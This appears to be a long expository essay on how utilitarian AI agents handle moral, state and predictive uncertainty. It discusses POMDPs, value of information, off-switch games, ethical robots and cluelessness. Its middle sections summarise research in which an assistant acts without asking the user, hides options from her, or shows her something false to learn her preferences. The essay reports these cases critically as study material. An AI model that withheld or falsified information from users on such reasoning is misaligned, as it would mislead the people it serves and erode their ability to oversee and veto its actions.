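Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also depend on the situation. The firefighting robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, but its duty to the patient doesn't depend on that forecast. They therefore multiply each credence by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the theory suits the situation, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Utilitarianism gets 0.1 for the left room, so its credence there falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. The robot can reliably assess the benefit of saving the patient, so utilitarianism's credence for the right room stays at 0.6. A more cautious version uses the smaller of the credence and the suitability number instead of their product, which gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.2 for the left room after rescaling.

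Context can also lower an agent's credence in theories that apply rules strictly. A ban on vehicles in a park wasn't written with ambulances in mind, so an emergency there should make the agent give less credence to a theory that simply enforces the ban.

With the cautious version, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room still scores 1.2, so the robot saves the patient, as it would have done without the adjustment. In another example, the adjustment changes the decision even though both theories favour the left room. Szabo and Modgil replace the duty with a second form of utilitarianism that uses rules where it has them and calculates where it does not. This theory scores the left room at 4 and the right room at 3, while ordinary act utilitarianism again scores them at 1 and 0. The second theory can rely on a rule for the right room, so the credence in that theory rises to 0.87 there.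 For the left room, both theories depend on the unreliable forecast, and the credences remain 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Utilitarianism with rules | 0.4 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot chooses the right room even though both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to follow a unanimous ranking. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible for a broad class of methods, including both of theirs. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined figures, and don't regard it as a defect. In their example, women had higher admission rates than men in each department of a university but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that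 were hard to get into.

That comparison doesn't help their case much, since the admissions figures are usually taken to show that the combined rate was misleading. The reversal also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, because the gap between the rooms is still 1. But the left room then scores 4 and the right room 3, so the robot goes left. If the credences were the same for both rooms, adding a constant could never change the decision.

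Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents should use either of their adjustments. An agent can also account for an unreliable forecast within the utilitarian calculation by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose 30 diabetics will die without the insulin if the blockade continues, and the robot lowers its probability that the blockade will continue from 0.9 to 0.1 after allowing for errors in its forecast. The expected number of lives saved in the left room falls from 27 to 3. The robot would still go left, but at any probability below 1 in 30 it would save the patient instead, without changing its credence in utilitarianism.

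## What the agent must know about the current state

The care robot may know exactly how bad each mistake would be and still be unable to tell whether the person in front of it is asleep or ill. It could tell if it had full access to the state, as an agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) always does. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes such an agent as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities", although it may be very uncertain about what its actions will do. A delivery robot of this kind knows which corridor it is in but not whether its wheels will slip at the next turn.

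An agent in a Markov decision process (MDP) needs no memory of earlier states or actions. Ronald Howard proved in 1960 that if the agent acts indefinitely and discounts later rewards, it has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. An agent with a limited number of steps left also needs to know how many remain, since a robot about to finish its last task has no reason to recharge.

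The state includes only facts that the effects of actions depend on, so the robot doesn't need to know the colour of the person's blanket. For a utilitarian agent, however, those facts can include the needs of people far away. A needless call may delay an ambulance for a patient elsewhere, and no sensor in the room can detect whether there is such a patient.

### When different states look the same

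Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that can move east or west along a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays where it is. The robot recognises the goal, but the other three squares look identical. If it is equally likely to start in any of those three, the average number of moves it needs depends on how it chooses its moves.

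| How the robot chooses | Average moves to the goal |
|---|---|
| Sees which square it is in and heads for the goal | 1.6 |
| Always goes east | 4.5 |
| Goes east three times in four, at random | 2.9 |
| Repeats east, east, west | 2.3 |

Always going east works well from the first two squares. From the fourth it takes ten moves on average, because the robot keeps pushing against the wall until a move misfires. Choosing moves at random helps because the robot then sometimes makes the right move in a square it can't identify. Memory helps more, because a robot that has gone east twice without finding the goal is probably at the far end.

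The care robot has a smaller version of this problem. If it can observe only that a person is lying still, any rule that maps this observation directly to an action must treat ill people and sleepers alike. Spaan notes in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that MDP-based methods have had many successes where the agent has a reliable signal of the state, but that in many domains the agent's sensors are too limited to provide one.

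### Belief states

A POMDP adds two things to the five parts of an MDP:

- a set of observations;
- an observation function, which gives the probability P(z | s′, a) of observing *z* when action *a* has led to state *s′*.

Full state access is the special case in which every observation identifies the state. At the other extreme, an agent that always observes the same thing learns nothing about the state from its observations.

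To act well between these extremes, the agent keeps a belief state, which is a probability for every state it could be in. Remembering only the most likely state isn't enough. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine an office robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It should probably look for a sign showing which floor it is on, but a robot that recorded only its best guess would have no reason to look.

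After each action and observation, the agent computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(z | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(z | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the agent takes the new observation into account. Multiplying by the factor in front of the sum gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by P(z | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

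In the row of squares, the robot starts by assigning a probability of one-third to each square other than the goal. If it goes east, the sum gives 0.07 for the first square, 0.30 for the second, 0.33 for the goal and 0.30 for the fourth. The robot then sees that it isn't at the goal, so the goal's probability becomes zero. Dividing the rest by 0.67 gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without finding the goal, the robot gives the fourth square a probability of 0.74.

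Suppose the care robot also has a sensor that listens to the person's breathing and is right 90% of the time, whether the person is ill or well. Listening doesn't change the person's condition, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.2, and only the observation can change it.

| | Person is ill | Person is well | New belief in illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69 |
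| No alarm | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.03 |

When a sensor that is right nine times in ten raises an alarm, there is still almost a one-in-three chance that the person is well. Healthy people cause a large share of the alarms because, in the robot's experience, they are four times as common as ill people.

### Why a belief can stand in for the state

The formula uses only the old belief, the action and the observation, so nothing else in the agent's history can affect the new belief. Suppose one care robot gets an alarm and then a reading without one, a second gets the same readings in the opposite order, and a third has never used its sensor. If errors in separate readings are independent, all three have a belief of 0.2 and should do the same thing.

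A sufficient statistic is a summary that loses no relevant information. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) for the result that a belief state is a sufficient statistic. A POMDP can therefore be turned into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent can fully observe its own belief even when it can observe little of the world, and the best policy for this MDP is also the best policy for the original problem. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, which makes POMDPs much harder to solve.

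The reward for an action in the new problem is an average over the states the agent might be in, as in the care robot's original calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so states to which it gives a probability of 0.9 occur 90% of the time. The average is therefore the agent's true expected reward, and the agent does not earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state, although it may appear to.

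### What a reading is worth

Without the sensor, the robot's best choice is to call, at an expected cost of 1.6. With it, the robot calls after an alarm and waits otherwise. It then makes a needless call with a probability of 0.08 and misses an illness with a probability of 0.02, so the expected cost is

0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 18 = 0.52

The reading is therefore worth 1.6 − 0.52 = 1.08. The robot should take it unless listening does more than 1.08 units of harm, for example by causing a delay. A perfect sensor would be worth the full 1.6.

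The reading has this value because it can change the decision. The robot calls at any belief above 0.1, so it calls at both 0.2 and 0.69, and an alarm doesn't change what it does. All the benefit comes from the cases without an alarm, when the robot no longer disturbs people who are probably well.

For the same reason, a second reading is worth nothing after an alarm. It would move the belief either up to 0.95 or back to 0.2, and the robot would call in both cases. After a first reading without an alarm, a second one is worth about 0.24, because an alarm would then raise the belief from 0.03 to 0.2 and the robot would call.

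The value of a single reading also depends on what the robot believed beforehand.

| Belief in illness before the reading | Best action without it | Value of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.05 | Wait | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | Either | 1.44 |
| 0.20 | Call | 1.08 |
| 0.40 | Call | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | Call | 0 |

The reading is worth most at the decision threshold, where the robot is most unsure what to do. It is worth nothing at a belief of 0.5, even though the robot is then most unsure whether the person is ill. An agent that tried only to reduce its uncertainty about the state would therefore take readings in the wrong cases.

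None of the values in the table is negative. Good's theorem about free information implies this for a single agent with a correct model, because the agent can always ignore what it observes. There is also a geometrical explanation. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* shows that, when a limited number of decisions remain, the best achievable payoff is a convex function of the state probabilities, made up of straight segments. The care robot's function has two segments, one for calling and one for waiting, which meet at 0.1. Because the function is convex and the possible new beliefs average out to the old one, the average of the best payoffs at the new beliefs is never below the best payoff at the old belief.

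### A sensor the robot trusts too much

All of this assumes that the robot's probabilities for its sensor are right. Suppose the sensor still correctly identifies 90% of healthy people but detects only half of all illnesses, because many patients sleep under thick blankets. The robot, however, continues to treat it as 90% accurate.

After a reading without an alarm, the robot's belief falls to 0.03 and it waits. The correct figure is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.72), or about 0.12, which is above the threshold. The robot now misses an illness with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.02, so its expected cost is 0.16 + 1.8 = 1.96, which is worse than having no sensor. If the robot knew how poor the sensor was, it would call regardless of the reading, and its expected cost would stay at 1.6.

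Repeating the reading can make the mistake worse. If a blanket blocks the sensor all night, ten readings without an alarm carry no more information than one, but a robot that treats their errors as independent will become almost certain that the person is well. The robot's list of possible states can also be incomplete. If the list includes illness and sleep but not a bed with only pillows in it, updating on more evidence will never give that missing possibility any probability.

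An agent without full access to the state therefore needs both good sensors and knowledge of how they fail. Kaelbling and colleagues assume the agent has a complete and correct model, and leave the problem of learning one to other work.

### Looking before acting

An agent that can gather information before it acts also has to decide when to stop. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

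When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one has an expected value of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, so listening is better. In a single decision, opening a door beats listening once the probability that the tiger is behind it falls below 0.1. Hearing the tiger once on the other side lowers this probability to 0.15, and hearing it there twice lowers it to 0.03. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If each sound indicates the correct side only 65% of the time, the required difference rises from two to five.

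The agent can follow this policy by keeping a count, without computing any probabilities. The designer does the calculation in advance and the agent applies a rule, as it could with the care robot's threshold. This isn't always possible, because in some POMDPs no finite amount of memory is enough for optimal behaviour.

Acting can also destroy information. With two steps left, the best policy starts by listening, however confident the agent is. If the agent opens a door first, the tiger moves, and the agent has to listen on its last step to avoid a blind guess.

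The POMDP framework needs no special category for actions that gather information, because almost every action both changes the world and provides information about it. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

### An agent that expects to find out anyway

Exact solutions to POMDPs are practical only for small problems, so designers often approximate. One well-known shortcut, QMDP, is usually credited to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It scores each action by

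Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting optimally with full state access. The agent accepts that it doesn't know the state now, but it values every action as if it will see the state immediately afterwards.

This formula does not include the observation probabilities. If two actions have the same effect on the world but one gives less reward because it also provides information, the agent always prefers the other, since it expects to get the information anyway.

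Suppose the care robot can call at once, stay put for a minute, or spend that minute taking a reading that disturbs the person slightly, a loss of 0.1 units. If the person is ill, each minute of delay adds a loss of 0.5 units. With QMDP, the robot assumes it will know by the end of the minute whether the person is ill. It therefore calculates an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for staying put, compared with 0.2 for the reading and 1.6 for calling, so it stays put. A minute later it has learned nothing and still puts the probability of illness at 0.2, so it makes the same choice again. Taking the reading and acting on it would have had an expected loss of about 0.7.

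In the tiger problem, an agent using QMDP listens only because listening carries the smallest penalty of the actions that avoid opening a door. If it could also wait without a penalty, it would wait forever. QMDP is more reasonable when ordinary actions soon reveal the state anyway, as when a robot passes signs on its way down a corridor.

### When the human and the assistant see different facts

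In the original off-switch game, the human knew everything the robot knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the state. As before, the AI assistant can act at once, switch itself off or defer to the human. Both want the same payoff, the human is perfectly rational, and there is no penalty for asking her. The best plan may still require the assistant to act without asking.

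In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained a piece of code for the job, and only the assistant can tell whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

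| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or 5, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The assistant does best by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. When asked, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, where it works but the user would have refused it because they couldn't identify it. If the assistant and the user could pool what they know, the expected payoff would be 2.

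If the human's observations include everything useful in the assistant's, there is a best plan in which the assistant always defers to her, and if the reverse is true, there is a best plan in which it never defers. Both results hold even if neither of them sees the whole state.

#### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less as the human learns more, although these two extremes suggest that it will defer more. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

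| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 6/6 = 1. If the user can see the full number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. She then refuses on 1.0 and agrees on the other two versions, so the expected payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6, or about 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the assistant always asked.

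The reason is that when the assistant asks only about type B code, being asked tells the user that the code is type B. If she can't tell version 1.0 from version 1.1, this information helps her too little to make up for the bad type A code that the assistant would run without asking. A user who can tell the versions apart makes the right decision about type B code on every version.

Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the human a limited message before it acts, can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a single extra message changes an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. If the assistant can communicate everything it observes, there is again a best plan in which it always defers.

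More information never lowers the payoff in any of these games as long as both sides follow the best joint plan. But a real user may draw the wrong conclusion from being asked, or none at all. Giving such a user more information can lower the payoff.

A utilitarian may have no objection to an assistant that acts without asking, since by assumption this raises the payoff for both sides. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. A user might accept a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75 to keep a veto over what happens to her files, and the table doesn't include that preference. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice, and their games last only one round. The examples do show that a shared goal and a rational human are not enough to guarantee deference.

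### Withholding information from the human

An assistant can also affect what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever have a reason to hide something from her. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given her strictly more information.

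Often the assistant has no such reason. In one example, it tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If she can't tell whether it worked, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant turns on logging before the installation, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, even though the log reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the user sees.

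#### Hiding options to give advice

This result changes when the assistant knows something the user doesn't. Suppose the user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software, but it can only hide entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, she picks the compatible version a quarter of the time when she sees the full list and chooses at random, and every time when the assistant hides the other three.

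This seems to contradict the rule that free information cannot hurt. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing single actions from whole policies. Hiding entries takes information away from a user who knows only that some are missing. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she gains information, because the versions still listed will all work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do.

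Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. In practice, many users won't know the policy. A user who takes the short list at face value will install the right version but may wrongly conclude that the others don't exist. The assistant could avoid this by telling the user which versions are compatible, and if it could send such messages without limit, it would never need to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues still expect the problem to matter, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

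#### Hiding facts to learn or to simplify

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics chips and only a little about the brand of its processor. Neither computer has the graphics chips, so her choice would reveal only her preference about the brand. The assistant can make one of them appear to have the chips and learn her preference about those, which it will need to know when it schedules a later job for her.

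This interference remains even when we consider the assistant's whole policy, and it is harder to defend than the short list because the assistant shows the user something false. The incentive to interfere disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. Emmons and colleagues explain that asking before every decision would be cumbersome when there are many. That is a reason to ask less often, but it doesn't by itself justify showing her something false.

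Human error is another reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues model a user who makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. With the summary, she always expects the better setting to be worth 4 more, so she chooses correctly about 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is 1, which lowers her average to 3.86.

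The gain is less than 2% and depends on the model of human error. A simulation suggests that the incentive grows as people become less reliable. In the simulation, a person picks one of five products, each with one quality that she can see and another that the assistant may be able to see. The assistant can hide products from her. If she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best to hide four of the five, which amounts to making the choice itself. If she chooses carefully, hiding too many products wastes what she knows. If the assistant has no private information, every product it hides lowers the average payoff.

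Better communication removes the reasons to hide versions from a list or to present a false choice. It doesn't help with the manual, because in that case the user could read everything the assistant knows for herself.

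## Predicting what each action will lead to

Suppose the care robot can see that a woman is ill and knows exactly how bad every possible outcome would be for everyone. It can call an ambulance, turn her on her side or give her water, but it can't rank these actions because it doesn't know what any of them would do to her. It lacks a transition model, the P in the expected-value formula. An agent can have a clear goal and full access to the current state and still lack this model.

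*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a versatile enough agent has learned the probabilities in a transition model, even if it learned what works by trial and error and never has to compute a probability. The proof covers agents that can pursue many different goals in a fully observed environment, and whose success never falls too far short of the best possible. An observer can work out the transition model from such an agent's choices. For example, a robot might have to bet on either at most three wheel slips in ten moves or more than three. Its choice shows which it treats as more likely, and bets on other numbers narrow the estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, though the model an observer can recover from a randomising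 agent is less accurate.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. But a utilitarian agent's model has to capture effects on anyone's welfare and predict them for actions that the agent is only considering.

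### Past records and new actions

An obvious source of these predictions is a record of past cases. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 ill people, 200 seriously ill and 800 mildly ill. The table shows the share who suffered lasting harm.

| | Nurse called an ambulance | Nurse did not call |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 80 of 160 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 40 (5%) | 76 of 760 (10%) |
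| Everyone | 82 of 200 (41%) | 106 of 800 (13%) |

A robot that took its probabilities from the bottom row would never call, since harm was three times as common when a nurse called. Yet calling reduced the risk in both groups. The bottom row is misleading because the nurses called mostly for people who were already likely to come to harm. The severity of the illness influenced both the action and the outcome, a problem known in statistics as confounding.

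The robot needs the probability of harm if it makes the call itself, regardless of who the patient is. If it can't tell how ill a new patient is, it should weight the two groups by their size. The probability of harm is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 if it calls and 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23 if it waits. It should call unless the harm done by the call itself outweighs the nine-percentage-point reduction in risk.

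This correction works only because the hospital recorded how ill people were. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) explains the requirement using the example of someone deciding whether to take aspirin. The records are free of confounding only if she can regard herself as interchangeable with both the patients who took it and those who did not. *From algorithms to action* (2022) recommends drawing a diagram of what causes what, to show whether a treatment's effect can be estimated from ordinary clinical records and which factors to adjust for. Even with the right diagram, the computation can be hard. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, and *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) shows that the error from confounding is then exactly zero.

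Full state access would also solve the problem, but only if the records included the whole state at every past decision, because then no common cause could be hidden. A robot that sees everything about today's patient still can't predict well if the old records left out what the nurses saw.

An agent can also make accurate predictions about the wrong thing. Suppose there is one ambulance and two patients. Without it, the first patient has a 0.90 probability of dying and the second has a 0.40 probability. With it, their risks fall to 0.88 and 0.10. A program that ranks patients by risk sends the ambulance to the first, which saves 0.02 lives on average, while sending it to the second would save 0.30. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that ranking people by predicted risk is a common way to allocate scarce resources, although it is best to rank them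 by how much the intervention would change their outcome.

Successful treatment can make a dangerous condition look harmless. If nurses have always rushed people with a certain heart complaint to hospital, and nearly all the patients recovered, a model of past outcomes will rate the complaint as low-risk, and a robot that relies on the model will delay sending the next patient there. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) warns that such models go wrong for the cases that responded most to past treatment.

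Programs that imitate experts have a related weakness. Suppose a surgeon looks at a scan that never enters the written notes, and operates only when the scan shows that surgery will help. Operations nearly always succeed in the notes, so a program trained on the notes will predict success even for operations it proposes without any scan. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) proves that retraining the program on the results of its own actions removes the error, because those actions don't depend on the hidden scan. But somebody has to carry out the actions first, which in this case means operating on people whom surgery doesn't help.

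### Robots with a consequence engine

An agent can also predict outcomes by simulating them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot and its surroundings. The engine starts from the current positions of everything in the arena and simulates each of the robot's possible next actions in turn. It rates the danger each action poses to everyone involved and passes the ratings to the part of the robot that selects actions.

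They explain the scoring with a robot, a human and a hole in the ground, where 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human and stops the fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

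If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, so here it goes right. Adding the two columns would give the same answer, since going right totals 8 and every other action totals at least 10. But if the collision rated 6 for both the robot and the human, going right would total 12. A robot that minimised the total would then let the human fall, while a robot following the rule would still go right. The engine predicts consequences as a utilitarian agent must, but the rule for choosing between actions is not utilitarian. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* gives the engine a more limited role, as a "governor" that blocks bad actions and leaves the choice among the rest to the robot's ordinary controller.

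In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human. It drove straight towards a hole it couldn't detect. It steered away from obstacles, so the first robot could save it by driving into its path. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could test around 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each.

Alone in the arena, the first robot always avoided the hole. With one other robot in danger, it saved that robot in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs. They then sent two robots towards the hole at once, in 33 runs. The first robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%, which works out at 3 runs with two rescues, 16 with one and 14 with none. Part of each action's score rewarded moving towards a robot in danger, so when two were in danger at equal distances, neither direction scored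 higher. Most of the successes came from small differences in starting position and timing, which made the engine detect one danger before the other. Gizmodo quoted a description of the robot in the 14 runs without a rescue as having "wasted so much time fretting over its decision", which makes the mechanism sound more complicated than it was.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis. A utilitarian wouldn't need an ethical reason to pick one of two equally good rescues, since either is right and the only mistake is to attempt neither properly. A coin toss at the start would probably have saved one robot in most of the 14 failed runs.

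Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, repeated the idea with two humanoid robots and two tables, one designated as dangerous. The robot with the simulator used the direction of the other robot's gaze to guess which table it was heading for. It then considered up to five places to go: the two tables and three points on the other robot's predicted path. It scored safety on a curve that rose from about 0.08 at the dangerous table to 0.92 half a metre away. If an action left the other robot with a safety score above 0.75, the action's value depended on the simulating robot's own safety and any order it had received. Otherwise, the value depended only on the other robot's safety.

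The experiment had five trials in each of four situations. The robot avoided danger when it had no orders and went to the dangerous table when told to. When the other robot was heading for danger, the robot intercepted it, even if that meant postponing an order. The rescuer never had more than one robot to rescue and could move more than twice as fast as that robot.

In both studies the experimenters supplied almost the whole goal and state. A motion-tracking system used reflective markers on the robots to give them everyone's position. The hole and the danger at the table existed only in software. The experimenters also wrote the danger scores, the order of priorities and the model of how the other robot would behave. In that simple model the other robot moved in a straight line, which worked in 2014 partly because the engine restarted from the true positions every half second. The successes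 show that simulation can produce useful predictions in real time when both conditions hold. They provide little evidence about a robot that must find the hole with its own sensors or learn for itself how people move.

### When others respond

The robot could rescue another robot by turning it away from the hole only because the other robot avoided obstacles. If the other robot had instead expected the rescuer to give way, the rescuer would have predicted badly. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) proposes simulators like the rescuer's as a basis for theory of mind, the ability to form a predictive model of oneself and others. Prediction is harder when the others have predictive models too.

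Suppose two rescue robots can each reach one of two people, on the left and on the right, before both people drown. If the robots go to different people, they save two lives. If they go to the same one, they save one. Let *q* be the probability that the second robot goes left. For the first robot,

EV(left) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

EV(right) = q × 2 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + q

so it should go left if *q* is below 0.5 and right if *q* is above 0.5. But the second robot is making the same calculation about the first, so *q* depends on what it predicts the first will do. Simulating the second robot in full would mean simulating its simulation of the first, and so on without end.

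Suppose two robots can each save one of two people, one on the left and one on the right. The robots have the same clear goal, and both can see the whole scene. If they also run the same program on the same data, they will always make the same choice and save only one person. If each tossed a coin instead, they would save 1.5 people on average. A convention such as "the robot with the lower serial number goes left" saves both people, because each robot can predict the other's action without simulating it.

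People also adapt to a policy over time. Of every 100 people the care robot found lying still, 20 were ill and 80 were well. If it calls an ambulance for all of them, some healthy people will learn to stir when they hear it coming. Once half of the healthy people do this, 60 people are left lying still, of whom 20 are ill, so the probability of illness has risen from 0.2 to 0.33. The robot's own behaviour has made the 0.2 figure wrong, although it was correct when measured.

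### Effects that nobody can foresee

Act utilitarianism counts effects however far in the future they occur, while the robots in Winfield's arena looked 10 seconds ahead. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that our inability to foresee most effects of our actions defeats consequentialism. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he reasons that many actions affect who will exist, and that these effects spread without limit through everything those people and their descendants do. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know whether an act is right. We could not know even that Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust. Since we plainly do know this, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

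Even trivial acts can have such effects. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people, which changes whom they meet and when, and before long somebody conceives a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Everything that child does is an effect of stopping to help.

J. J. C. Smart compared distant effects to ripples on a pond, which soon fade to nothing. Greaves rejects this because the number of affected people grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that good and bad effects will cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, to about 8 units after 100 effects and 80 after 10,000. She accepts Lenman's conclusion that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that the actual consequences of helping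 an old lady will be better than those of walking past.

An agent that maximises expected value doesn't need that confidence. Let E and F be two distant futures. Perhaps helping would lead to E and walking past would lead to F, or perhaps it is the other way round. If the agent has no reason to think one of these more likely, it gives both the same probability *p*, and they contribute

p × [U(E) − U(F)] + p × [U(F) − U(E)] = 0

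to the difference between the two actions. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, an equally plausible story has the dictator result from walking past. The unforeseeable effects may be enormous, but they cancel in expectation, and the benefit to the old lady decides the matter.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If we know nothing about a book's colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, while listing ten colours gives it 1/10. Greaves replies that this contradiction rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. We rightly use it for a coin we know nothing about, and medical statistics often start from a similar assumption.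 The two stories about the dictator match so exactly that equal probabilities seem just as reasonable there.

Other replies don't depend on the principle. *Clues for consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so an agent can follow those patterns without tracing the results of any single act. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that what matters is a separate question from whether we can track it. This argument defends utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, but an agent that uses it as a decision procedure still has to be able to estimate some consequences.

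#### Bednets

In some cases the unforeseen effects don't cancel out. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and this may matter far more in total. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare. It is unclear how to weigh these arguments against one another.

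Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is 10 units and the effect through population is either +30 or −30. If the good effect has a probability of *p*, the donation is worth

10 + 30p − 30(1 − p) = 60p − 20

compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 1/3. An agent that can only say that *p* is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 doesn't know whether the value is −2, 16 or something between.

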